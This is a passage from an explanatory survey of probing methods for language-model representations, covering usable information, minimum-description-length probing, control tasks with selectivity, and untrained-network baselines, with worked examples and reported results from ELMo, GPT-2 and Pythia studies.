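Mutual information does not account for how much computation it takes to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without that much computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors the observer can use.

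For a label Y and an input X, they define the smallest average loss that any member f of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no input. The *usable information* is the reduction:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, it is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains. The definition requires that a member of V can always ignore its input, so usable information is never negative.

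The Othello labels show how much usable information depends on V. Suppose the representation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y records whether they are equal. The mutual information is 1 bit, because a and b determine Y. A linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. For probes with a hidden layer, it is 1 bit. If a later layer of the network computes Y and stores it as a separate number, the usable information for linear probes rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

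Usable information can thus increase as the network processes its input, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is not a contradiction, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Probing therefore has a sensible object of study again, namely how usable a network makes the information in its input. If a network turns a sentence into vectors from which a linear probe can read the grammar, it has made the grammar easier to extract, even though the sentence already contained it.

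The definition also turns the dispute about probe capacity into a question of which quantity to measure. A linear probe estimates the information usable by linear predictors, while a large non-linear probe estimates the information usable by a larger family. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows with the complexity of the family. The usable information for a very flexible family is therefore hard to estimate from a small dataset.

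### Choosing a family of probes

Xu and colleagues leave the choice of V to the experimenter. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tries to derive it from a principle. Two networks that assign identical output scores to every input can still use different coordinates internally. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, their final-layer representations differ only by an invertible affine transformation, which may rotate, stretch and shift the space. It argues that a good probe family should not be sensitive to such differences. If a probe in the family can produce a set of scores on one network, some probe in the family should be able to produce the same scores on the other.

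Many families satisfy this condition, including the set of all continuous functions, which is far too powerful, so the paper also requires the family to have a finite number of dimensions. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1. A probe of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of activations, which is enough for the Othello colours, because 1 − a − b + 2ab is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ.

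A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 activations would have about 8.4 million coefficients for each label. The experiments used a much smaller version that multiplies two weighted sums of the activations and adds a linear term. On a task that tests agreement between tokens, this smaller probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, so using only linear probes would have badly underestimated what was decodable.

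This is a good argument against probes whose results depend on the choice of coordinates. It does not settle how powerful a probe should be, because the principle permits probes of every degree. The proof about equivalent networks also covers only the final layer, whereas most probing experiments compare middle layers.

Researchers can also report accuracy over a range of probes, from simple to complex, instead of choosing a single capacity. Belinkov describes this proposal, which comes from another 2020 paper by Pimentel's group. This separates properties that a small probe can recover from those that only a large probe can. However, it is hard to define what makes one probe more complex than another. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the number of layers is a poor measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough.

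### Measuring effort in bits

The definition of usable information assumes that the experimenter has found the best predictor in the family, however many examples that took. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that takes the number of examples into account. It is based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that compresses it most.

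They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. Without a probe, Alice can use a *uniform code*, which treats all K labels as equally likely and uses log₂ K bits per label.

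Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so the *online code* builds one up along the way:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They use the same architecture, training procedure and random seed, so they obtain the same probe.
3. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
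4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S, the total code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The experimenter doesn't have to transmit anything. It is enough to train a probe on each growing part of the dataset, measure its loss on the next block and add up the results.

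#### An invented example

Suppose there are 800 examples with four possible labels, so the uniform code costs 2 bits per label and 1,600 bits in total. An experimenter trains the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B. After training on all 800 examples, both probes are 95% accurate on a separate test set. They differ in how quickly they learned:

| Labels in block | Examples available for training | A, bits per label | B, bits per label | A, cost | B, cost |
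|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 60 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80 | 160 |
| **800** | | | | **390** | **690** |

Accuracy is the same for A and B, but the code for B is 300 bits longer. The *compression*, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code, is 4.1 for A and 2.3 for B. A probe can find the pattern linking A to the labels from 100 examples, but it needs several times as many for B.

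#### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and their control task with random labels. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the training set had 950,028 words. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real tags | Online code, random labels |
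|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags. The random label depends only on the word, so a probe that has memorised it is always right, whereas the tag of a word like "drink" also depends on context, which layer 0 lacks. But memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes a lot of data, and the code for the random labels is 1.7 times as long as the code for the real tags. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random labels for eight of ten probe architectures, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

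Code length also separated the layers more clearly than accuracy did. With one random seed, a probe on layer 1 was more accurate than a probe on layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), but with another seed layer 2 was ahead (97.48% to 97.38%). The two layers' code lengths differed clearly for all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

As a check, they used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. The loss function includes the number of bits needed to send the weights, and less precise weights take fewer bits. Training on this loss removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, the random-label task, which needed more data, also needed a larger probe. Its probe kept 214 and 137 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49. The code lengths were 267 kbits for random labels and 163 kbits for real tags, close to the online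 results.

Belinkov cites some evidence that description length is related to a network's behaviour. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when the property was easy to extract by this measure. This is only a correlation, but ordinary probe accuracy has often not correlated with behaviour.

### What code length still depends on

Voita and Titov report that, unlike accuracy, code length is stable when the probe changes. Their data support this for the real tags, whose online code at layer 2 varied only between 107 and 116 kbits over the ten architectures. For the random labels, however, it ranged from 696 kbits for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 1,016 kbits for one with a hidden layer of 50 units. The code for the random labels was always longer than the code for the real tags, but the ratio varied between six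 and nine depending on the probe.

All ten architectures also belonged to the same broad family, with one or two hidden layers. On the hypothetical Othello representation, a linear probe would need a full bit to encode each label, however many examples it had seen, while a probe with a hidden layer would soon need almost none. Measuring code length therefore requires choosing a probe family, just as measuring usable information does.

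The online code does not directly penalise a large probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no term for model complexity, since the sender never transmits the model. A probe with millions of weights can therefore still have a short code if it generalises well from few examples. The method does account for the probe's complexity, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) says, but only indirectly, through the amount of data the probe needs. The variational code includes the weights in its length, but how much they add depends on which weights the experimenter treats as likely in advance.

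The two codes sometimes rank layers differently. Voita and Titov also tested ELMo on relation classification, in which the probe predicts the semantic relation between two phrases. The variational code was slightly shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (8.0 against 8.4 kbits), but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 (8.6 against 8.8). In a coreference task, in which the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the codes gave opposite results on whether training the network had helped. At layer 2, the online code was shorter for the trained network than for one with random weights above layer 0 (55 against 65 kbits), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3).

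#### Blocks and dataset size

The block schedule affects the result because the first block takes the same number of bits for every representation. Suppose the first block in the 800-label example is 200 labels long instead of 100. It now takes 400 bits for both representations. The totals rise to 540 bits for A and 740 for B, so B's code is 1.4 times as long as A's instead of 1.8 times. Voita and Titov kept the uniform part small by starting with only 0.1% of their data and roughly doubling the amount at each step. The final block then contains half of the labels, all encoded with a single probe trained on the other half.

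Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that dataset size can reverse the ranking of two representations. They plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Accuracy depends on the height of this curve at one dataset size, and code length is the area under the curve up to that size. Mutual information corresponds to the height that the curve approaches with unlimited data. If the curves for two representations cross, which one ranks higher depends on how many training examples the experimenter uses.

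Their example uses random strings of d bits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions, and the label is 1 if the number of 1s in those positions is odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string. Suppose d is 100 and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that predicts labels from the copy is 90% accurate however many examples it sees, and encoding the labels takes about 0.47 bits each. A probe on the raw string can only guess until it has seen about 100 examples. It can then solve a set of equations for the hidden rule and makes no more errors, so encoding all the labels never takes more than 100 bits. The raw string gives higher accuracy after about 100 examples but a shorter code only after about 213, so the two measures disagree between these sizes. The example assumes the probe can solve the equations. An ordinary neural probe might never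 find the rule, and the noisy copy would then remain ahead.

Whitney and colleagues recommend stating in advance what loss counts as solving the task. One of their measures is the number of examples a probe needs to reach that loss. The other, *surplus description length*, adds up only the loss above it. Neither measure depends on dataset size, provided the dataset is large enough for the probe to reach the target. The experimenter still has to choose the target, and that choice can determine which representation scores better. With a target of 0.5 bits per label, the noisy copy succeeds immediately, but only the raw string can reach 0.1 bits.

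#### Comparing concepts by code length

Code length still depends on task difficulty, because a harder task takes more bits even if the network represents the concept equally well. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* divides the uniform code by the code length. This corrects for the number of labels but still favors larger datasets, which spread the bits used for learning over more labels. If the experimenter in the invented example had stopped after 400 labels, the compression for A would have been 800/310, or 2.6, instead of 4.1.

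Unequal label frequencies raise compression too. If 95% of the labels in a two-class task are the same, a code based on label frequencies alone needs 0.29 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for the uniform code. A probe that ignores the activations can then achieve a compression of almost 3.5. Voita and Titov mention the frequency-based code as another simple reference, and it is better for comparing concepts because it removes this advantage.

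In their results for layer 1 of ELMo, the online code compressed part-of-speech labels by a factor of 58.8 and coreference labels by a factor of 4.0. The part-of-speech task had 48 labels and about two million examples, while the coreference task had two labels and about 208,000 examples. The uniform code therefore used 5.6 bits per label for part of speech and 1 bit for coreference, and the part-of-speech probe had about ten times as much data to learn from. The compression figures alone do not show that ELMo represents parts of speech better than coreference.

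## What do control tasks measure, and when do they mislead?

Voita and Titov took the random labels in their experiments from Hewitt and Liang's *control task*. This task uses the same inputs and label set as the real task, but the label given to each word has no linguistic basis.

### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter follows four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
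2. Draw a tag for each type at random. Hewitt and Liang drew from the frequencies of the real tags, so that common tags would stay common.
3. Relabel every token, in both the training and the test text, with its type's random tag.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels, using the same representations, and measure its accuracy on the test text.

If "drink" is randomly assigned the label "adverb", it has that label in both "to drink" and "the drink". No network can have learned this assignment during its training, because it didn't exist yet. The probe can still learn it, because the label stays the same wherever the word occurs. If each token had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out text better than chance.

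Hewitt and Liang look for probes that score high on the real task and low on the control task. They measure this with selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies.

They also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find a word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. Because the label is a position in the sentence and sentences differ in length, they randomly assign each word type one of three rules: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word or to the last word.

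Even a perfect memoriser can't know the label of a word it has never seen, which puts a ceiling on control accuracy. Let s be the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training text, and c the accuracy of guessing on the rest. The memoriser is right on all of the first group and on a fraction c of the second, so

ceiling = s + (1 − s)c.

With s = 0.97 and c = 0.10, the ceiling is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.10, or 97.3%. A probe that scored 97.3% on the real tags and had memorised every random label would have a selectivity of zero. If s were 0.80, the ceiling would drop to 82%, and a probe with the same real accuracy would have a selectivity of 15.3 points, even if it had memorised everything it could. Selectivity is therefore hard to compare between datasets whose training and test vocabularies overlap to different degrees.

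### Results for different probes

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their default multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
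| Linear, dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4% | 94.1% | 3.4 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The default probe with one hidden layer is 0.1 points more accurate than the default linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain on the real tags may reflect the probe's greater capacity rather than anything about ELMo. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in their 25 models, where multilayer probes for dictionary forms were more accurate than linear ones but less selective.

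Later papers sometimes cite Hewitt and Liang for a stronger claim than their results support. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), for example, describes linear probes as simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task. The ELMo results show only that linear probes memorise less than larger ones, and the linear probe still learned 71.2% of an arbitrary labelling.

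Limiting the size of the probe worked best for tagging. Reducing the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also helped, presumably because random labels take more data to learn. On dependency edges, however, the smaller training sets greatly reduced accuracy. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was more effective there. Hewitt and Liang caution that each method worked only in a narrow range of settings.

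Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer taggers. But the dependency experiments included a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together and adding up the weighted products, and dropout raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. That is well above the 7.9 from the setting Hewitt and Liang chose by hand. (Their text gives 16.7 as the selectivity without dropout, but their table shows 6.6.) Early stopping had little effect on tagging but made the multilayer dependency probes more selective.

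### How selectivity reversed a comparison between layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained contextualiser, their ELMo-like network with random context-processing weights. They give accuracy and selectivity for each, and subtracting one from the other recovers the control accuracy. For the linear probe:

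| Representation | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextualiser | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe on layer 1 is slightly more accurate than the probe on layer 2 but has lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity helps with tagging and is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the input. The layer 1 probe might therefore be more accurate because it uses word identity, not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

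The recovered control accuracies show that layer 2 could be more selective without containing anything more about parts of speech. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random labels, and the 5.4-point rise in selectivity is the difference between these falls. If a layer kept every feature useful for tagging but blurred the features that distinguish one noun from another, real accuracy would stay the same, control accuracy would fall, and selectivity would rise only because the layer had lost information about word identity. Hewitt's post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

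Li and Subramani's results include a similar case. As two language models trained, probes for a word's dictionary form tended to become less accurate, but their selectivity gradually rose, especially in the middle and later layers. Wherever both happened, control accuracy must have fallen faster than real accuracy.

The comparison with the untrained contextualiser gives a better argument for layer 2. Probing accuracy is almost the same on both, with the linear probe scoring 0.3 points higher on layer 2 and the probe with one hidden layer scoring 0.1 points lower. Control accuracy differs much more, and is lower on layer 2 by 10.5 points for the linear probe and 7.3 points for the other. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe with less access to word identity must use some other information to reach the same accuracy, and that this information must have emerged in training.

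Lower control accuracy may mean that the probe had less lexical information to tag with, but it doesn't prove it, because tagging needs less precise information about words than the control task does. A probe must tell "table" from "chair" to predict their random labels, but it only has to identify both as nouns to tag them. A layer could therefore lose the difference between the two words and still encode that both are nouns.

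The reversal also did not occur with every probe. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes and both tasks, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Its accuracy on the real task fell from 89.7% to 84.5%, while its accuracy on the control task fell slightly less, from 83.0% to 78.3%. The selectivity of the dependency probe with one hidden layer did rise, from −1.0 to 1.4.

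### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

To learn a control task, a probe must identify which word a vector represents and then map that word to its label. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This is true of the mapping, but how easily the probe can identify the word depends on the network.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem when they tested a new kind of probe on GPT-2. They put the sentence and the word of interest into the model's input and used its next-token prediction as the tag. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the input. They compared this method with a linear probe and a multilayer probe, on the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

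| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random labels | Selectivity | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises the most. On the untrained model, it barely beats a rule that always guesses the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues resolved this conflict by looking at accuracy on the random labels, which was lower for all three probes on the untrained model than on the trained one. Control accuracy therefore doesn't come from the probe alone.

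In prompting, the prefix works through the network's own layers, so random weights disable the probe as well as the representation. The large drop for prompting therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the representation. The linear and multilayer probes are classifiers separate from the network, so their drops of 13 and 24 points are better evidence.

Training had the opposite effect on ELMo's control accuracies, which were lower on the trained layers than on the untrained contextualiser. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, from which words are easy to identify, whereas Li and colleagues reset the whole network. Both results imply that selectivity penalises a representation for making words easy to identify, even if the probe doesn't use word identity on the real task.

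This objection matters less when an experimenter uses selectivity to choose between probes on a single layer, because every probe receives the same vectors and any difference in control accuracy must come from the probes. Selectivity therefore supports choosing a 10-unit probe over a 1,000-unit one better than it supports ranking ELMo's layers.

### Are random labels a fair comparison?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but object to how Hewitt and Liang construct them. Giving each word type one label removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic task, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. They also point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label it saw for a word in training and guesses the most common label for any new word. Its accuracy equals the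 ceiling given above.

One reply is that the control is supposed to reward memorisation, since that is what it measures. The lookup table also has an advantage over a probe because it sees the word itself, while the probe must identify the word from a vector. But the objection does show a problem with subtracting the two accuracies, because the real and control tasks differ in ways that can make control accuracy too low or too high as an estimate of how well the probe could do from word identity alone.

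When similar words have similar real labels, a probe's accuracy on random labels underestimates how well it can predict the real ones from lexical information. A probe that has seen "quickly" and "slowly" tagged as adverbs may tag "calmly" correctly without having seen it, because the vectors are similar. Random labels have no such pattern. The underestimate can be large for English part-of-speech tags, since fastText vectors alone remove most of the uncertainty about them.

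Control accuracy is too high when the real labels depend mainly on context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured selectivity for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every point for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and the distance between a word and its parent. These properties depend little on the word's identity, which alone determines the control labels. Hewitt and Liang's probe with one hidden layer showed the same effect on dependency edges, scoring 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

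Negative selectivity doesn't mean that the network lacks the property. In Wang and colleagues' models, selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, while control scores hardly changed for any of the 12 properties. In their main analysis, they measured only when each curve rose fastest, so subtracting a nearly constant control made little difference. When they repeated the analysis with raw scores, the conclusion changed for one of the 12 properties in each model.

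Pimentel and colleagues also question selectivity as a goal. They see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, because learning words is part of learning a language. Hewitt and Liang can answer that it matters where the memorising happens. If the probe stored a word's tag from its own training labels, its accuracy on that word is not evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang also look for high accuracy along with high selectivity, and accept that a multilayer probe may be better for dependency edges, because the bilinear probe misses some syntactic information.

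The two groups also disagree about what the probes' mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear taggers and ten taggers with one hidden layer. The taggers with a hidden layer distinguished nouns from adjectives better, but often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a proper noun, and so produced a category that the network's representation did not indicate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, and that this is a reason to use an even better probe. Neither group tested Hewitt and Liang's explanation.

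### When the word already determines the label

Some real tasks are almost control tasks. Li and Subramani's probes for dictionary form were very accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero at all depths. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy. But a word's dictionary form hardly depends on context ("walked" belongs to "walk" in almost any sentence), so in both the real task and the control, the probe has to map each word form to a fixed label. A probe that can identify words will do well on both, whether or not the network represents "walk" and "walked" as related.

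Inflection also follows largely from the word form, yet its selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. The number of labels may explain much of the difference. The linear probe for dictionary forms has many more labels, so it has many more weights and can memorise more. Selectivity was meant to correct for capacity, but here capacity differs between the two concepts, so the scores don't show which one the models represent better. Training the probe on "walk" and testing it on "walked", for example, would show more directly whether the network groups forms of the same word.

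### Control tasks in recent work

Several recent studies keep the original design. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset one random tag and uses it throughout the training, validation and test text. Wang and colleagues extend the idea to properties of word sequences, such as how probable a word is given the previous one. They assign each random label to a pair or triple of tokens instead of a single word.

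Their training and test data for these properties shared no pairs or triples, however, so nothing the control probe memorised could help it on the test. This makes s zero in the ceiling formula, and the control probe can only guess. Wang and colleagues scored these probes by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always predicting the average. The control probes' R² was negative throughout, so subtracting it raised selectivity above the real probe's own score.

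*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a character occurs in a word, leaves out control tasks because its training and test sets share no words, so a probe can't score well by storing a count for each word. This is arguably a simpler way to exclude memorisation than subtracting control-task accuracy, but it doesn't exclude patterns that carry over to new words, such as longer words tending to contain more of a given character.

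Other studies use the name "control task" for a procedure that can't measure memorisation. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning that the label must stay with a word type. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual question-answering benchmark a random answer letter from A to D and tests its probes by cross-validation. Each question's random letter is independent of the others, so no probe, however large, should beat 25% on questions it hasn't seen. Selectivity was above 25 points in all five versions of the model at the position where the model produces its answer, and below 10 at another position. These results are useful, but selectivity here is little more than the probe's accuracy above chance.

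Shuffled labels can still help rule out a specific confound. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any link between a label and its position. Control accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the accuracy expected from position alone, so position couldn't explain the accuracies close to 100% on the real labels.

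A control can also expose an overly generous scoring rule. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained multilayer probes to predict the answers to short prompts. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the top ten. Accuracy exceeded 0.82 for the colours of objects, but Nadaf rejected six such results because the probes had not passed the control. He attributes the high scores to label frequencies. There are few common colours, so ten guesses will often include the right one.

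Random labels cannot rule out a surface feature that varies with the real labels, because randomising the labels also breaks that link. A probe that uses the feature will do well on the real task and badly on the control, so it will appear highly selective. Some recent studies therefore add a second kind of baseline. *Excess Separability* requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled training labels with a classifier that uses only the text.

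Wang and colleagues' experiment on subject–verb agreement includes both a control task and a simple baseline. The probe receives the representation of a sentence's beginning and predicts whether the coming verb will be singular or plural. In the control task, the label is instead assigned at random to the last token before the verb, regardless of the real subject. They also measured how well that token alone predicts the real label, using a rule that chooses whichever verb form, singular or plural, followed the token most often in training. This rule was 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common form. A probe with 90% accuracy would therefore be only about 5 points better than the one-token rule, even if the probe did badly on the random labels.

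## What does an untrained network show as a baseline?

To measure a baseline, the experimenter takes the same architecture with random weights instead of trained ones and trains the same kind of probe on its activations, keeping the original labels that a control task would replace. That probe's score is the *random-initialisation baseline*. The amount by which the trained network's score exceeds it estimates what training contributed.

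Belinkov lists four studies from 2018 to 2020 that used this baseline and found that probes could decode a good deal from random features. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so something other than training must explain these scores.

### Why random weights support accurate probes

A random layer still computes a function of its input, and it rarely maps two different inputs to the same activations. If an untrained network assigns "drink" and "table" different random vectors, a probe can learn from its training labels which tag goes with which vector.

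Random weights also pass on much of the input's structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a simple argument for this. Suppose the input x is a sum of feature directions plus some noise,

x = Dz + noise,

where z contains the strength of each feature and the columns of D are the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

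Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The features keep the same strengths, and only their directions change. A linear probe has to learn the directions from its training labels anyway, so it loses little accuracy unless W maps the input to too few dimensions.

The non-linear parts of a network can even make a property easier to read. In the Othello example, a piece is black when ownership (a) and turn (b) are equal, which no linear probe could detect. Now add one hidden unit with arbitrary weights, such as

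u = max(0, a + b − 0.5).

This unit is 0 when a and b are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.5 when both are. The weighted sum 1 − 3a − 3b + 4u is then 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can now recover the colour. Nobody trained the unit for this, and many other weights would have worked.

A wide layer contains hundreds of such units, each combining the inputs in a different way. Engineers have long used this in *reservoir computing*, where they keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the readout. They have applied the method to speech recognition and time series prediction.

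### Trained and untrained encoders in 2018

In an early and detailed comparison, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained some to predict words, some to translate English into German, some to generate the next sentence (skip-thought), and some to reproduce their input (autoencoding). They left others untrained.

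Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 detailed grammatical categories that largely determine how it combines with its neighbours. They trained the probes on all of the labelled sentences, on 10% and on 1%. The table compares the best layer of the untrained networks with the best layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, and with a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

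| Task | Share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe trains on all the labels, the untrained network is only 3.1 points behind the trained one on parts of speech. It also beats the most-frequent-tag rule, so its random recurrent layers must have given the probe some information about the surrounding words. With 1% of the labels, the gap grows to 15.3 points and the untrained network falls below the rule.

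Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labelled examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test whether the activations contain the information needed for this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes did worse on this task with all the trained networks than with the untrained ones. But they tagged more accurately with the trained networks, so that advantage must come from something other than information about word identity. Hewitt and Liang later reasoned in the same way about the untrained version of ELMo.

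Whether training appeared to help could even depend on how much data the probe had. On parts of speech, every autoencoder scored below the untrained networks when the probe was trained on all the labels, but above them when it was trained on only 1% of the labels. The autoencoders had learned something useful about words, but with enough labels a probe could learn more from the untrained networks' activations.

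The baseline also matters when comparing layers. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a translation network was better for tagging than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in their untrained networks, where the first layer scored about 3 points higher. The architecture may therefore explain the order, so the result is poor evidence that training on translation makes a network store grammar in its lower layer.

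### The random-features theorem

Kutluozen and colleagues use a classical result about random features to explain why a high linear-probe score can be uninformative. They work with images that a program draws from a few numbers (the latent variables), such as the positions of the objects. A linear probe predicts these variables from a network's activations, and its score is R², the share of a latent variable's variance that the predictions explain. They call this *forward* R² because the probe predicts the latent variables from the representation.

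Let the network have d random features, none of which ever exceeds K in size, and let there be k latents. The theorem assumes that each latent can be written as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by its own coefficient. R limits the typical size of these coefficients, so a latent that is a more complicated function of the image needs a larger R. If

d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, some linear readout recovers all the latents with a total mean squared error of at most ε. The proof takes four steps:

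1. By assumption, each latent is an average over infinitely many weighted random features.
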